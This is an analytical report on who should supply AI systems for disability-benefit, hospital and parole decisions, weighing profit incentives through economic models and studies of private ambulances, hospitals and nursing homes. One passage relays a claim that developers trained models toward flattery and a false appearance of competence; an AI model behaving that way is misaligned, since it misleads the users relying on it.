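# Profit incentives and public AI in health, welfare and justice: deciding who should provide the systems

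## The argument, and the decision it bears on

Hospitals, benefit agencies and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets treatment, who receives a payment and who leaves custody. Support has grown since 2023 for the argument that companies are the wrong suppliers for these systems, because a company can earn more by taking less care than the public needs. Supporters argue that public bodies or non-profit organisations would take more care.

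The argument bears on the decision of who should provide a public body's AI system. For example, a benefits agency with a backlog of disability claims and too few caseworkers might want software that reads each claim, estimates whether the claimant meets the rules, and helps a caseworker decide. Suppose its director has three offers. The first is from a commercial supplier, meaning a company that builds or runs an AI system and whose owners keep the profit. The second is from a university foundation. This would be non-profit provision, in which the system comes from an organisation that may not distribute its surplus to owners. The third is from the agency's own data team. This would be public provision, in which a public body builds or runs the system itself. A hospital that wants to rank patients for a care programme has the same choice, as does a parole board that wants a risk score.

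In practice the offers overlap. The agency's own team would probably rent computing power from a company, and the foundation might adapt a model that a company trained. So the useful question is who controls the parts of the system where mistakes arise.

### Why health, welfare and justice are sensitive

A sensitive public use is a use of AI where an error can deprive a person of treatment, income or liberty, and where that person can't easily choose another provider. In an ordinary market, sellers notice when shoppers stop buying a bad product. But a claimant whom the software wrongly marks as fit for work can't take the claim to another agency, and may never learn that software was involved.

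The claimant also has no contract with the supplier. The agency does, but it mostly sees the price, the speed and the number of complaints, so it may not notice the harm. A wrongly refused payment even appears in its accounts as a saving. Officials do hear about the opposite errors, such as paying someone who doesn't qualify or releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, because these tend to leave an overspend or a victim.

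The software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss, whose view Willison relays in *Ethical Applications of AI to Public Sector Problems*, similarly says that a private company can accept a certain failure rate, while failure in the public sector can be a matter of life or death. This contrast is a little too simple, because every public service also has a failure rate that someone in government tolerates. The difference lies in who can go elsewhere, which varies by use. Some patients can change hospitals, some claimants have a charity to help them appeal, and a prisoner has almost no choice.

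### What care consists of

For the supplier of such a system, care is a set of tasks, each of which costs money or reduces sales.

A supplier may have developed its software on another region's claims, and its accuracy there is a poor guide to its accuracy locally. Suppose a tool catches 90% of ineligible claims and wrongly flags 5% of eligible ones. Among 1,000 claims of which 100 are ineligible, it flags 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of its flags are mistakes. In a region where only 10 claims in 1,000 are ineligible, the same tool flags 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so roughly five in six of its flags are mistakes. To discover this by testing on the local population, the supplier needs local records, people to establish the right answer for each, and probably some months before the contract starts to pay, and the result may lose it the contract.

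Checking errors by group is a separate task, because an average can hide large differences. If the software wrongly refuses 3% of claimants in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and 23% of the remaining tenth, the overall rate is 5%, which can look acceptable. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *AI Ethics Are in Danger* lists cases of unequal error, including facial analysis software used by police that misidentified at least three Black men. Checks by group require data on characteristics such as ethnicity and disability, which may be hard to get. They can also oblige the supplier to fix or disclose problems the buyer had not asked about.

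After a system launches, rules and forms change and different people apply. Monitoring has to catch the errors that follow. Wrong refusals are difficult to catch because they leave no record of a mistake unless the claimant appeals, so someone has to redo a sample of refused claims by hand every month. If the contract fixed the price at signing, the supplier pays for all of this monitoring out of its margin.

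Explaining a decision means giving the claimant a reason specific enough to contest. That takes engineering work, may expose methods the company wants to keep secret, and may lead to more appeals, which the agency needs staff to handle. Correcting a mistake means repairing the software and reopening the past decisions the mistake affected. A company that does this thoroughly creates records that anyone suing it could use.

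Declining an unsuitable use costs a supplier more than any other task, because it loses the whole sale. Kaplan-Moss wants public bodies to avoid software that claims to predict social behaviour, because he thinks nearly all of it does no better than guesswork. He also accepts systems that help a person decide, but not systems that act without one. A supplier who agreed with him would have to turn away an agency that wanted automatic refusals, and a less scrupulous competitor could then take the contract.

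All this shows that companies face a temptation, but they may resist it, since a good safety record can win contracts and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to test their systems. How far they resist depends on what buyers can observe and what courts will punish.

### The argument as its proponents make it

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders made the argument in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published in Schneier on Security in August 2026. They write that the large developers worked on making their models better at using the web and staying within their guardrails, and the models improved, but that the developers have given less attention to flattery and false confidence. They attribute this to the developers' choice to train models to please users with flattery and "the appearance of competence" when they could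 have constrained the models to act in users' interests.

Their main example comes from medicine. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. Which of these happens, they write, is "a question of market incentives".

The example is a good one, but it supports less than the essay's argument needs. The practice manager decides to dismiss the four doctors, and the assistant's supplier has no say in it. A publicly built assistant would not change that manager's incentives, and a public hospital with a shrinking budget could make the same decision. The essay is also stronger on diagnosing the problem than on public provision. Its closing reforms are to charge companies for energy and environmental costs, tax their profits, enforce antitrust law and widen directors'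 duties. Its only example of public development is the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers, in the authors' view, have an incentive to produce a public good.

In a white paper, the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes public AI, predicts that when AI companies have to cut costs, fact-checking and safety "may be the first to go". It cites companies that had already laid off their AI ethics staff, and compares them with England's privatised water firms, which by its account extracted profits from money meant for repairs. It regards public accountability as a hard requirement in many sensitive uses, and expects the requirement to spread to law, education and health care. It adds that an accountable developer might deliberately leave out features that do social harm, which amounts to the duty to decline.

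Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, worries more about what companies never build. The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* argues that a purely commercial industry will favour a narrow set of profitable applications. Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) proposes a parallel set of projects that runs on "non-commercial incentives". By Mozilla's count, non-profit laboratories had put nearly $1 billion into open-source AI, while hundreds of billions of dollars were going into private AI.

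Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that governments that contract out their technical work lose the people who could judge it. They blame this practice for high consulting fees, work of uneven quality, and failures such as the launch of the US government's health insurance website. In-house specialists could both build systems and assess what private suppliers offer. On this view, the benefits agency would gain from employing them even if it ends up buying from a company.

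Most of this writing concerns general-purpose models (large AI models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots) and the power of the few companies that make them. A tool that sorts disability claims is much narrower in scope. The same reasoning about incentives applies to it, but the proponents' examples seldom come from a benefits office or a parole board, so they can't establish what happens there.

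### Public AI and the public option

Support for public AI predates the term. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) trace it in *An Alternative to Regulation* to a 2019 *New York Times* op-ed, in which Ben Gansky, Michael Martin and Ganesh Sitaraman called for a public research consortium. The proposal became more ambitious after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023, Schneier, Farrell and Sanders warned in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy* of businesses deploying poorly tested systems in a battle for market share. Two months later, Schneier and Sanders published *Build AI by the People, for the People* in *Foreign Policy*, an essay that the Public AI Network credits with the phrase "public AI". Schneier and Sanders reasoned that a single training run for a competitive language model cost more than $100 million, and that governments were among the few bodies besides large companies able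 to pay.

Others have since proposed more definitions. Vincent and colleagues require that public bodies fund, provide and govern the models. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, requires only that the public have some real control, even if the state owns and produces nothing. It places projects on a six-level scale. Open components that companies share rank near the bottom, and the top level includes Alia, a language model that a public research centre in Spain trained on its own supercomputer. This report uses the common core of these definitions, so public AI here means AI models, computing or tools that are publicly funded, publicly accountable and open to public use.

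Public AI and public provision can exist without each other. A claims tool that the benefits agency's team writes, and that nobody outside the agency can use, is public provision without public AI. A company could also build its commercial claims tool on a publicly funded model. The model would be public, but the company would still decide whether to test the tool on local claimants.

A public option is a narrower idea, a publicly provided service offered alongside private ones. The term entered American debate in 2009, when Congress considered a government health plan that would compete with private insurers, as Sitaraman and Alstott recount in *More Than Meets the Eye* (2021). Public schools are an older example. Unlike proposals to nationalise the companies, a public option leaves them in business. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* expresses the hope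 that public models would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match.

That mechanism depends on choice, which people lack in sensitive public uses. A parent can compare a public school with a private one, but a prisoner can't ask for the public risk score in place of the commercial one. The agency chooses which system to buy, so competition from a public option protects prisoners only if the agency cares about the errors that affect them and can measure those errors.

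### Two claims, and the order of the decision

The argument is that commercial suppliers take too little care in sensitive public uses, and that public or non-profit suppliers would take more. The second claim does not follow from the first, though people who accept the first often assume it does. If a company skipped local testing to save money, that counts against the company, but it doesn't show whether the agency's own team, with a fixed budget and a minister who wants the backlog gone, would have done the testing. Finding that out requires comparing different suppliers on similar work.

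Several proponents concede part of this. In their 2023 essay, Schneier and Sanders allow that public development might bring lower quality and slower innovation, but think wider access would justify both. That trade-off is easier to accept for a general chatbot than for a tool that decides on someone's income. Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI risks irrelevance unless it is good, or at least competitive. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Lockwood, writing from inside the AI infrastructure business, doubts that government can keep up and complains that position papers on public AI often rest on ideas six months out of date. Suzanne Kahn, who supports public options, warns in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit* (2026) that a corrupt administration can use them to enrich itself between elections.

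Proponents also disagree about non-profits. Mozilla counts them as part of the solution, but Schneier and Sanders argued in 2023 that non-profits are no substitute for government because donors are fickle and leaders change. They gave OpenAI's departure from its non-profit origins as an example. The director therefore has to judge the foundation's offer and the in-house offer separately.

The decision has six steps. The director first asks whether a supplier of this particular system could profit from taking less care, then reads the payment terms to see what they reward. The director next compares how commercial, non-profit and public suppliers have performed on similar work. If the company's offer still looks best apart from the incentive problem, the director tries to correct that problem through the contract, liability and regulation. If that fails, the agency chooses a form of public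 or non-profit provision. Whoever runs the system, the agency then measures whether claimants are safer.

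## Testing whether a supplier can profit from taking less care

A supplier can profit from taking less care if it keeps the money it saves and nobody can make it pay for the harm. This depends on the contract as much as on the company, because a supplier can't safely cut something that its customer measures and enforces. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem, with private prisons as its main case. The model suits the director's problem because it also covers public managers, whose weakness is instead that they gain too little from changing anything, even for the better.

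### The Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model

A government hires a manager to run a service. They agree a price for a basic version, but they can't foresee every situation, so the contract leaves many choices open. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which adds a benefit of β(i), net of the cost of the improvement. Both sides can see all this, but neither could prove it to a court, so the contract can't reward or punish it. The outcome depends on who has the right to change the service in situations the contract doesn't cover.

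A private owner has that right. The owner can cut costs without asking, and because the price is fixed, keeps the whole saving c(e), while the public bears the harm b(e). Improvements work differently. The government never agreed to pay for them, so the owner has to negotiate a higher price, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The private owner therefore maximises

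c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i

A public manager needs permission for either kind of change. The government counts the lost quality before it approves a cut, so the two sides bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i). But the government could also replace the manager and keep part of that gain, because colleagues will have learned some of the manager's ideas. The letter λ stands for the share that would leave with the manager, between 0 and 1. The manager can bargain only over that share and gets half of it, so a public manager maximises

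(λ/2)(c(e) − b(e) + β(i)) − e − i

A low λ means that public employees have little to gain from good ideas. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes their weak incentives to the softer budgets that managers without control rights face. If that is right, making the agency's data team harder to replace would not make it more inventive.

### A worked example

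Suppose c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The private owner maximises 4√e + 2√i − e − i. A little more cost-cutting effort brings in 2/√e per unit and costs 1, so the owner stops where 2/√e = 1, at e = 4. A little more quality effort brings in 1/√i per unit and also costs 1, so the owner stops at i = 1. The calculation leaves out the harm b, so the owner makes the same choices however large it is.

For the public manager, λ/2 is 0.25. If b = 3√e, the manager maximises 0.25√e + √i − e − i. The marginal return is now only 0.125/√e on cost-cutting effort and 0.5/√i on quality effort. Setting each equal to 1 gives √e = 0.125, so e is about 0.016, and i = 0.25. If b = √e, a cut does less harm, so the manager gains more from it. The first term becomes 0.75√e, so √e = 0.375 and e is about 0.141, while i stays at 0.25.

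Total surplus is what everyone gains together, c − b + β − e − i. (The value and cost of the basic service are the same under both owners, so they drop out.)

| Harm b | Who runs it | e | i | c − b + β − e − i | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3√e | Private owner | 4 | 1 | 8 − 6 + 4 − 4 − 1 | 1.0 |
| 3√e | Public manager | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.375 + 2 − 0.016 − 0.25 | 1.86 |
| √e | Private owner | 4 | 1 | 8 − 2 + 4 − 4 − 1 | 5.0 |
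| √e | Public manager | 0.141 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.375 + 2 − 0.141 − 0.25 | 2.73 |

Whether public or private ownership is better depends on how much harm unseen cost-cutting does relative to what it saves. Public ownership is better when the harm equals three-quarters of the savings, and private ownership is much better when it equals a quarter. Both fall short of the surplus that perfect contracts would produce, which is 4.25 in the first case and 6.25 in the second.

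With these functions, the two owners do equally well when the harm is about five-eighths of the saving, but this threshold depends heavily on λ. If the public manager is irreplaceable (λ = 1), public ownership is better once the harm exceeds a third of the saving. As λ approaches 0, the harm has to exceed seven-eighths of the saving. So the director needs to estimate how motivated the agency's own team is, as well as the harm.

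In Hart and colleagues' model, costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower. They favour private refuse collection, because a cheaper crew does little damage. They also favour private weapons makers, because invention matters greatly and the buyer can test a weapon against written requirements. For prisons they see a reasonable case for public provision, since savings on guards can lead to violence and there is less to invent. Software for disability claims is like weapons in that it's improving quickly, which makes a company's drive to improve it valuable, but like prisons in that the buyer has trouble seeing the harm from a wrong refusal. People who cite the model in favour of public AI should probably give more weight to the value of private innovation than they usually do.

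### Two assumptions that matter for a benefits agency

Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. They acknowledge that this could be false, for example when a contractor fails to train prison guards. The assumption could easily be false for AI. If b = 5√e in the example, private ownership gives a surplus of −3. Under public ownership, the manager would find no cut worth proposing, and the surplus would be 1.75.

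They also assume at first that the official in charge wants what society wants. But the director's agency records a wrongly refused payment as a saving. Suppose the official ignores the harm and approves any cut that saves money. With b = 5√e, the public manager would then choose e = 0.25, and the surplus would fall from 1.75 to 1.0. That is still far better than −3, but only because the manager gains so little from cutting costs. A minister could remove that advantage by tying the team's bonuses to savings.

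Politicians' self-interest can also distort the choice of supplier. Hart and colleagues argue that a politician who takes bribes will privatise too much, because companies will pay for contracts, while one who wants to reward public-sector unions with jobs will privatise too little.

### Paying only for what can be measured

Paying for results instead of a fixed price, as a director who worries about quality might do, can backfire. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers cheated. In 1989, one in South Carolina passed pupils the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

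Suppose a worker divides the day between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and finds both equally tiring. The worker will do some of each only if an extra hour pays the same for both. An extra hour on the unmeasured task pays nothing, so any bonus for the measured task will draw all the worker's effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is therefore a flat wage, even when the measurement is perfect. This argument assumes, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do, that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, which seems true of most caseworkers.

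A flat wage and a flat price have different effects, though. An employee on a salary who skips a check gains perhaps an easier afternoon. A company on a fixed price gains the cost of the check. So a fixed-price contract stops the supplier from chasing a bonus, but leaves it with the cost-cutting incentive in Hart and colleagues' model. Savings-share payment, which means paying a supplier a percentage of the public money its decisions save, as the US health insurance scheme Medicare does in its WISeR programme, adds a bonus for a result that wrongful denials improve. (A wrongful denial is the refusal of care, benefit or release to someone entitled to it under the rules.)

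Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and giving another person the rest. At the agency, a company could run the software while salaried staff recheck a sample of the refusals.

### When non-profit status helps

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of contract failure explains the appeal of the foundation's offer. A buyer who can't tell good service from bad can't hold the seller to a bargain. A non-profit can't pay its surplus to owners, so it has less reason to lower quality to save money, and Hansmann thought this reassurance could be worth some loss of efficiency. One of his main examples was the nursing home, according to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025). Residents are often too frail to judge their care, complain or leave, and the bill is often paid by an insurer with less at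 stake. A benefits agency that buys software to assess claimants is in much the same position as the insurer.

Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that the theory fits donors but not customers. The objection matters little here, because an agency resembles a donor in that it pays for a service other people receive and has trouble finding out what they got.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, worked out when the effect should appear. In their model, an entrepreneur collects the price first and then chooses the quality, q, which costs c(q) in cash. Each unit by which quality falls hurts the entrepreneur by k, through a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. The owner of a company raises quality until the extra cost per unit, c′(q), equals k. The head of a non-profit can enjoy a surplus only through perquisites such as better offices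 and longer holidays, which are worth only a fraction d as much to them as cash, so they raise quality until d × c′(q) = k. If c(q) = q²/2, k = 1 and d = 0.5, the company delivers a quality of 1 and the non-profit delivers 2.

If k is zero, however, both deliver nothing. Non-profit status weakens the temptation to cut quality, but someone in the organisation still has to care about quality or fear for its reputation. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that non-profits aren't generally more trustworthy. Poor work takes less effort as well as less money, so managers who value their leisure will cheat in either kind of organisation. An untrustworthy and inefficient provider also gives up less by becoming a non-profit, so the status is a poor signal of trustworthiness.

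Hwang and Lund add that non-profit managers have no shareholders to remove them, and that state attorneys general lack the resources to supervise them carefully. Hwang and Lund believe a strong sense of purpose, which in Glaeser and Shleifer's terms means a high k, can take the place of shareholders. The director could look for signs of that purpose, such as a foundation having published a bad test result or turned down a contract.

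Even a conscientious foundation may not get the contract. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, entrepreneurs choose non-profit status when customers will pay enough extra for quality they can't see. An agency that must accept the lowest bid can't pay extra for quality. The commitment not to profit from taking less care also lasts only as long as the foundation can't turn itself into a company and keep the gains.

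### Which AI qualities a contract can protect

Contractible quality is quality that the parties can write into a contract, measure and enforce. Uncontracted quality matters to the people affected, but the parties haven't specified it in the contract or can't enforce it. The more of a system's quality is uncontracted, the larger b is likely to be. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU, recommends contract terms on performance measures, testing information, audit rights, model updates and notice of incidents. Most of these terms give the buyer information, but the buyer still has to decide what level of quality to demand.

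| Quality | What a contract can require | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on an agreed test set | A minimum score on claims the supplier hasn't seen | Errors on claims unlike those in the test |
| Uptime | A minimum share of hours in service | Very little |
| Errors by group | A maximum gap between groups | Errors in small groups, or in groups nobody records |
| Decline in accuracy over time | Retests on recent claims | Errors between tests, and disputes over who caused them |
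| Quality of explanations | A reason and a rule in every refusal letter | Reasons that are wrong or useless to the claimant |
| Ease of appeal | Deadlines for handing over records | Claimants who give up |

Uptime is easy to check. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, and automatic logs settle any dispute. Accuracy on a test set is harder to judge because the score depends on who wrote the answers. If the "correct" answers are the agency's past decisions, software that repeats past wrongful denials will score well. The supplier might also train its software on the test claims, much as the South Carolina teacher handed out answers, so the agency has to keep those claims secret.

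Errors by group fall in between. Even when the agency has the data to calculate the gap, the result is unreliable for small groups. If the true rate of wrong refusals is 5%, a sample of 100 eligible claims will usually contain between one and ten wrong refusals. A supplier accused of breaching a 5% limit because the sample contained eight could reasonably blame chance. The agency would have to pool several months of results, and claimants would bear the errors in the meantime.

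Even if monthly rechecks show that accuracy has fallen, the supplier may blame a change in the agency's forms, and a court would have trouble deciding who was right.

Explanations are even harder to specify and check. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) reports that principles such as explainability rarely become requirements that a buyer can put in a tender, use to compare suppliers and verify after launch. Hart and colleagues found a similar problem in prison contracts, where the American Correctional Association's 463 standards usually required a written policy on a subject without specifying what the policy should be. A contract that demands "a reason for each decision" could have the same weakness. The agency could instead give welfare advisers a sample of refusal letters and ask whether they could draft an appeal from each one. This test would cost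 some money, but it would let the contract cover part of what makes an explanation good.

The number of appeals is a misleading measure of how easy it is to appeal. A low number may mean that the software makes few mistakes, or that claimants can't work out how to challenge them. A supplier with a target for fewer appeals could meet it by making letters more confusing. The agency also runs much of the appeal process, so it can't blame only the supplier if appealing is difficult.

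To apply the test, the director can take one task at a time and ask what would happen if the supplier stopped doing it. Suppose the company planned to recheck 200 refused claims a month by hand, at $50 each, but the contract doesn't require it. If the company stops, it saves $10,000 a month without breaching the contract. If the rechecks would have caught a fault that wrongly refuses 20 people a month, each entitled to $800 a month, those people lose $16,000 in the first month, and the monthly loss grows as more people are wrongly refused. Because the agency keeps this money, an economist might count only the hardship and the cost of correcting the errors as harm. Even then, the harm could exceed the saving within a few months. The company's offer fails the test on this task until the contract requires the rechecks or someone else does them.

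### Whether other pressures protect quality

Critics of this reasoning can point out that most companies sell things whose quality no contract fully describes, and that many of those things are good. Competition is one reason they are good. Hart and colleagues agree that if people buy a service directly, can judge it and have plenty of suppliers to choose from, a private supplier loses money whenever quality drops and so has exactly the right incentives. They think this could work for schools but are more doubtful about health care, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skipped something to save money.

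When a public body chooses on someone else's behalf, suppliers compete to please the public body. Hart and colleagues consider letting judges choose among private prisons, which might reward the better ones. But some judges might prefer a worse prison as a harsher punishment, and prisons would then compete to be harsh. An agency under pressure to cut spending could likewise lead suppliers of claims software to compete to treat claimants worse. Competition on price can do harm too. ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, won the contract by heavily underbidding a rival, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR was able to comply while using people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

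The hope of repeat business protects claimants if the agency learns about wrongful denials before it renews the contract and can switch suppliers cheaply. It protects them less if the agency judges suppliers by speed and savings, because the agency may then favour a careless one at renewal. Hart and colleagues note that a government can also replace a public contractor that does a bad job, so this pressure isn't limited to companies.

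Reputation has a similar limit. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that it can substitute for non-profit status, as it does for makers of luxury cars. Car buyers drive their cars and tell other people about them, but agencies hear about suppliers from other agencies, which mostly know about price and delivery. A supplier's reputation will reflect harm to claimants only if somebody measures that harm and publishes it under the supplier's name. Diamond buyers can rely on the Gemological Institute of America, a non-profit that certifies stones it doesn't sell. The equivalent for AI would be an independent assessor, a body that tests a system but doesn't sell it, run it or gain from its savings.

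Liability can work even when the buyer is indifferent, because the injured person brings the case. But that person has to discover the error, show that the software caused it and have enough at stake to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The supplier also has to be the one that pays. A seriously injured patient with a lawyer may meet these conditions, but a welfare claimant who has lost $800 a month and doesn't know that software was involved almost certainly won't, unless many claimants can sue together.

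## What comparisons of public and private services have found

The best evidence on whether ownership affects quality comes from studies of ambulances, hospitals, nursing homes and job counselling, and none of it concerns AI. These services resemble software for disability claims in that a public body usually pays for them and the people who depend on them often can't choose the provider or judge its work.

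Public and private providers are hard to compare fairly because they tend to serve different people. If a private hospital's patients are younger than a public hospital's, fewer of them will die even if the care is no better. Researchers can adjust for age and past illness, but medical records leave a lot out. The most convincing studies therefore use situations in which people end up with a public or private provider almost by chance.

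### Public and private ambulances in Stockholm

In Stockholm County, the dispatcher usually sends the nearest available ambulance, whoever owns it. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) used this practice to compare public and private ambulances across about 1.1 million call-outs from 2009 to 2016. Private firms handled almost 60% of them, under five-year contracts that paid a roughly fixed sum each year.

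Where people live still affects which ambulance they get, because the public provider is based mainly in the inner city and the private firms in the suburbs. So Knutsson and Tyrefors divided the county into rectangles of about 190 by 130 metres and compared only patients who had called from the same rectangle. They then checked 36 characteristics that patients had before the ambulance arrived, such as age and earlier diagnoses. Only two differed significantly between patients of public and private ambulances, about as many as would by chance.

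The contracts let the county fine firms whose crews were slow to set off, and the county monitored how long crews took to reach the patient. Private crews set off 8 seconds sooner than public crews and arrived 61 seconds sooner. But no fine depended on whether patients survived. About 31% of all patients died within three years, and a private ambulance raised that risk by 0.42 percentage points. Private firms served about 100,000 patients a year, so this amounts to about 420 additional deaths among each year's patients.

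The most likely cause is that private crews left more people at home. Public crews left 10% of their patients at home, and the rate for private crews was 3.2 percentage points higher. Private crews also recorded fewer cases of heart disease and stroke, and more often chose a vague category such as "general other". There was no difference for cardiac arrest, which is difficult to miss. The firms earned nothing by leaving people at home, so Knutsson and Tyrefors blame staffing. Private employees worked at least 17% more hours and earned at least 7% less per hour. About 21% of them left their jobs each year, compared with 13% at the public provider. Some of the other evidence on working conditions is weaker, because it comes from newspapers and unions.

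If these decisions explain the whole gap in deaths, about one in eight of the additional patients left at home died within three years because they were left there, which seems high. Knutsson and Tyrefors defend the size of the effect by citing medical studies in which proper treatment of heart disease and stroke cut deaths by 26% to 65%. But those conditions made up only about a third of the hospital admissions that the private crews' patients missed, so the crews' other decisions probably mattered too.

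The private firms cost about €94 per hour of service, compared with €117 for the public service, and saved the county up to €6.2 million a year. The lost years of life were worth €10 million a year on the most cautious estimate. Hart and colleagues' assumption that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings therefore seems to have been wrong in Stockholm.

The study's main weakness is that it compares one public provider with only two or three private firms. If the public provider had unusually good managers, the estimated effect of public ownership would include the effect of their management. Tyrefors leads a follow-up project, *Procure Better*, at the Swedish economics institute IFN, on whether stricter tender requirements can improve the services private firms provide.

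Comparing suppliers by their own figures can be misleading. In the Stockholm data, patients of the private ambulances had a lower raw death rate than patients of the public ones, because they were younger and healthier. A county that looked only at these rates would have concluded that the private firms were safer.

### Public and private hospitals in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own hospitals. Veterans aged 65 and over can use these or go to a private hospital at Medicare's expense. In an emergency, the choice can depend on which ambulance company answers the call, because some companies take veterans to the VA more often than others. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2022) used these differences to study 401,319 ambulance rides between 2001 and 2014. Going to a VA hospital lowered the risk of death within 28 days by 4.5 percentage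 points, or 46%, and spending by about $2,600, or 21%. The true reduction in the risk of death could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.0 points.

The VA differs in more than ownership. All the veterans in the study had used it before, so its doctors already had their records. It also coordinates care between departments. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Study suggests veterans are more likely to survive after receiving emergency care* (2022) notes that the VA pays its doctors a salary, which gives them no financial reason to overtreat or undertreat patients.

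Chan and colleagues studied veterans who used only private hospitals to test whether records and coordination matter. Before 2010, these veterans gained almost nothing from being taken to the hospital they had used most. After federal reforms encouraged private hospitals to adopt electronic records and coordinate care, being taken there lowered their risk of death by about 1.9 percentage points. Private hospitals can therefore probably reproduce some of the VA's advantage without a change of ownership.

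Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Privatization*, followed 258 public hospitals that came under private control between 2000 and 2018. They estimate that by 2018 the privatizations were each year causing about 920 additional deaths and saving local governments $694 million, or about $750,000 per additional death. Total admissions of low-income patients in the local area also fell, so private hospitals there did not make up for the loss of access.

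These two studies compare public with private control, not non-profit with for-profit care. Only about a third of American hospitals are for-profit, so "private" includes many non-profits. A director can't use either study to choose between a company and a university foundation.

### Separating profit from private equity and debt

Comparing for-profit with non-profit hospitals isolates the effect of profit better than comparing private with public ones, since both groups are private. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit and 798 non-profit hospitals in ten US states, using records of more than 1.17 million Medicare admissions. In for-profit hospitals, the risk of death within 30 days was 1.13 percentage points higher for medical patients and 0.48 points higher for surgical patients. The researchers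 attribute 40% of the medical gap and 45% of the surgical gap to nurse staffing, which they measured by asking nurses whether their workloads were safe. The for-profit hospitals could apparently have afforded more nurses, since their operating margin averaged 6.9%, compared with −1.8% for the non-profits.

But this study covers only one year, and patients were not assigned to hospitals even approximately at random. The researchers adjusted for illness, hospital size and teaching status, but the hospitals may differ in other ways that affect survival. The result is weaker evidence of cause than the Stockholm study, although it's more relevant to the foundation's offer.

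Several of the most alarming results about for-profit care are specifically about private equity. A private equity firm buys companies with investors' money and loans, typically makes each company take on the debt, and often sells it within three to seven years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 American nursing homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017. All the homes were for-profit, so the study compared private equity firms with other for-profit owners.

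After a private equity purchase, homes took in lower-risk patients, which hid part of the harm. A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed deaths rising by 2%. Gupta and colleagues corrected for the change in patients by using how far people lived from each home, which partly predicts who goes to a private equity home because people tend to choose one nearby. This raised the estimate to 11%, counting deaths during the stay and the following 90 days. Nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%, and interest payments rose by more than 200%. Quality fell most in homes with heavy financial liabilities, which suggests that debt caused some of the decline. Gupta and colleagues can't fully rule out that the firms picked homes that were going to get worse, although they found no sign of decline before the purchases.

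Hospitals show a similar but less consistent pattern. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals of the same ownership type, covering about 4.8 million stays. Complications that patients acquired in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25% relative to the other hospitals, or from about 18 to 23 per 10,000 stays. Deaths within 30 days of discharge didn't change relative to the other hospitals. Kannan and colleagues caution that they can't prove the purchases caused the rise in complications, since the firms chose which hospitals to buy.

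A 2025 study by some of the same researchers did find additional deaths. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that after private equity firms bought hospitals, their emergency departments had 7 more deaths per 10,000 visits, on top of a baseline of 52, and cut salary spending by 18%. The researchers think the cuts probably caused the deaths. But intensive care units cut salary spending by 16%, and Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in deaths there. These units also transferred more patients to other hospitals, which may have hidden some harm.

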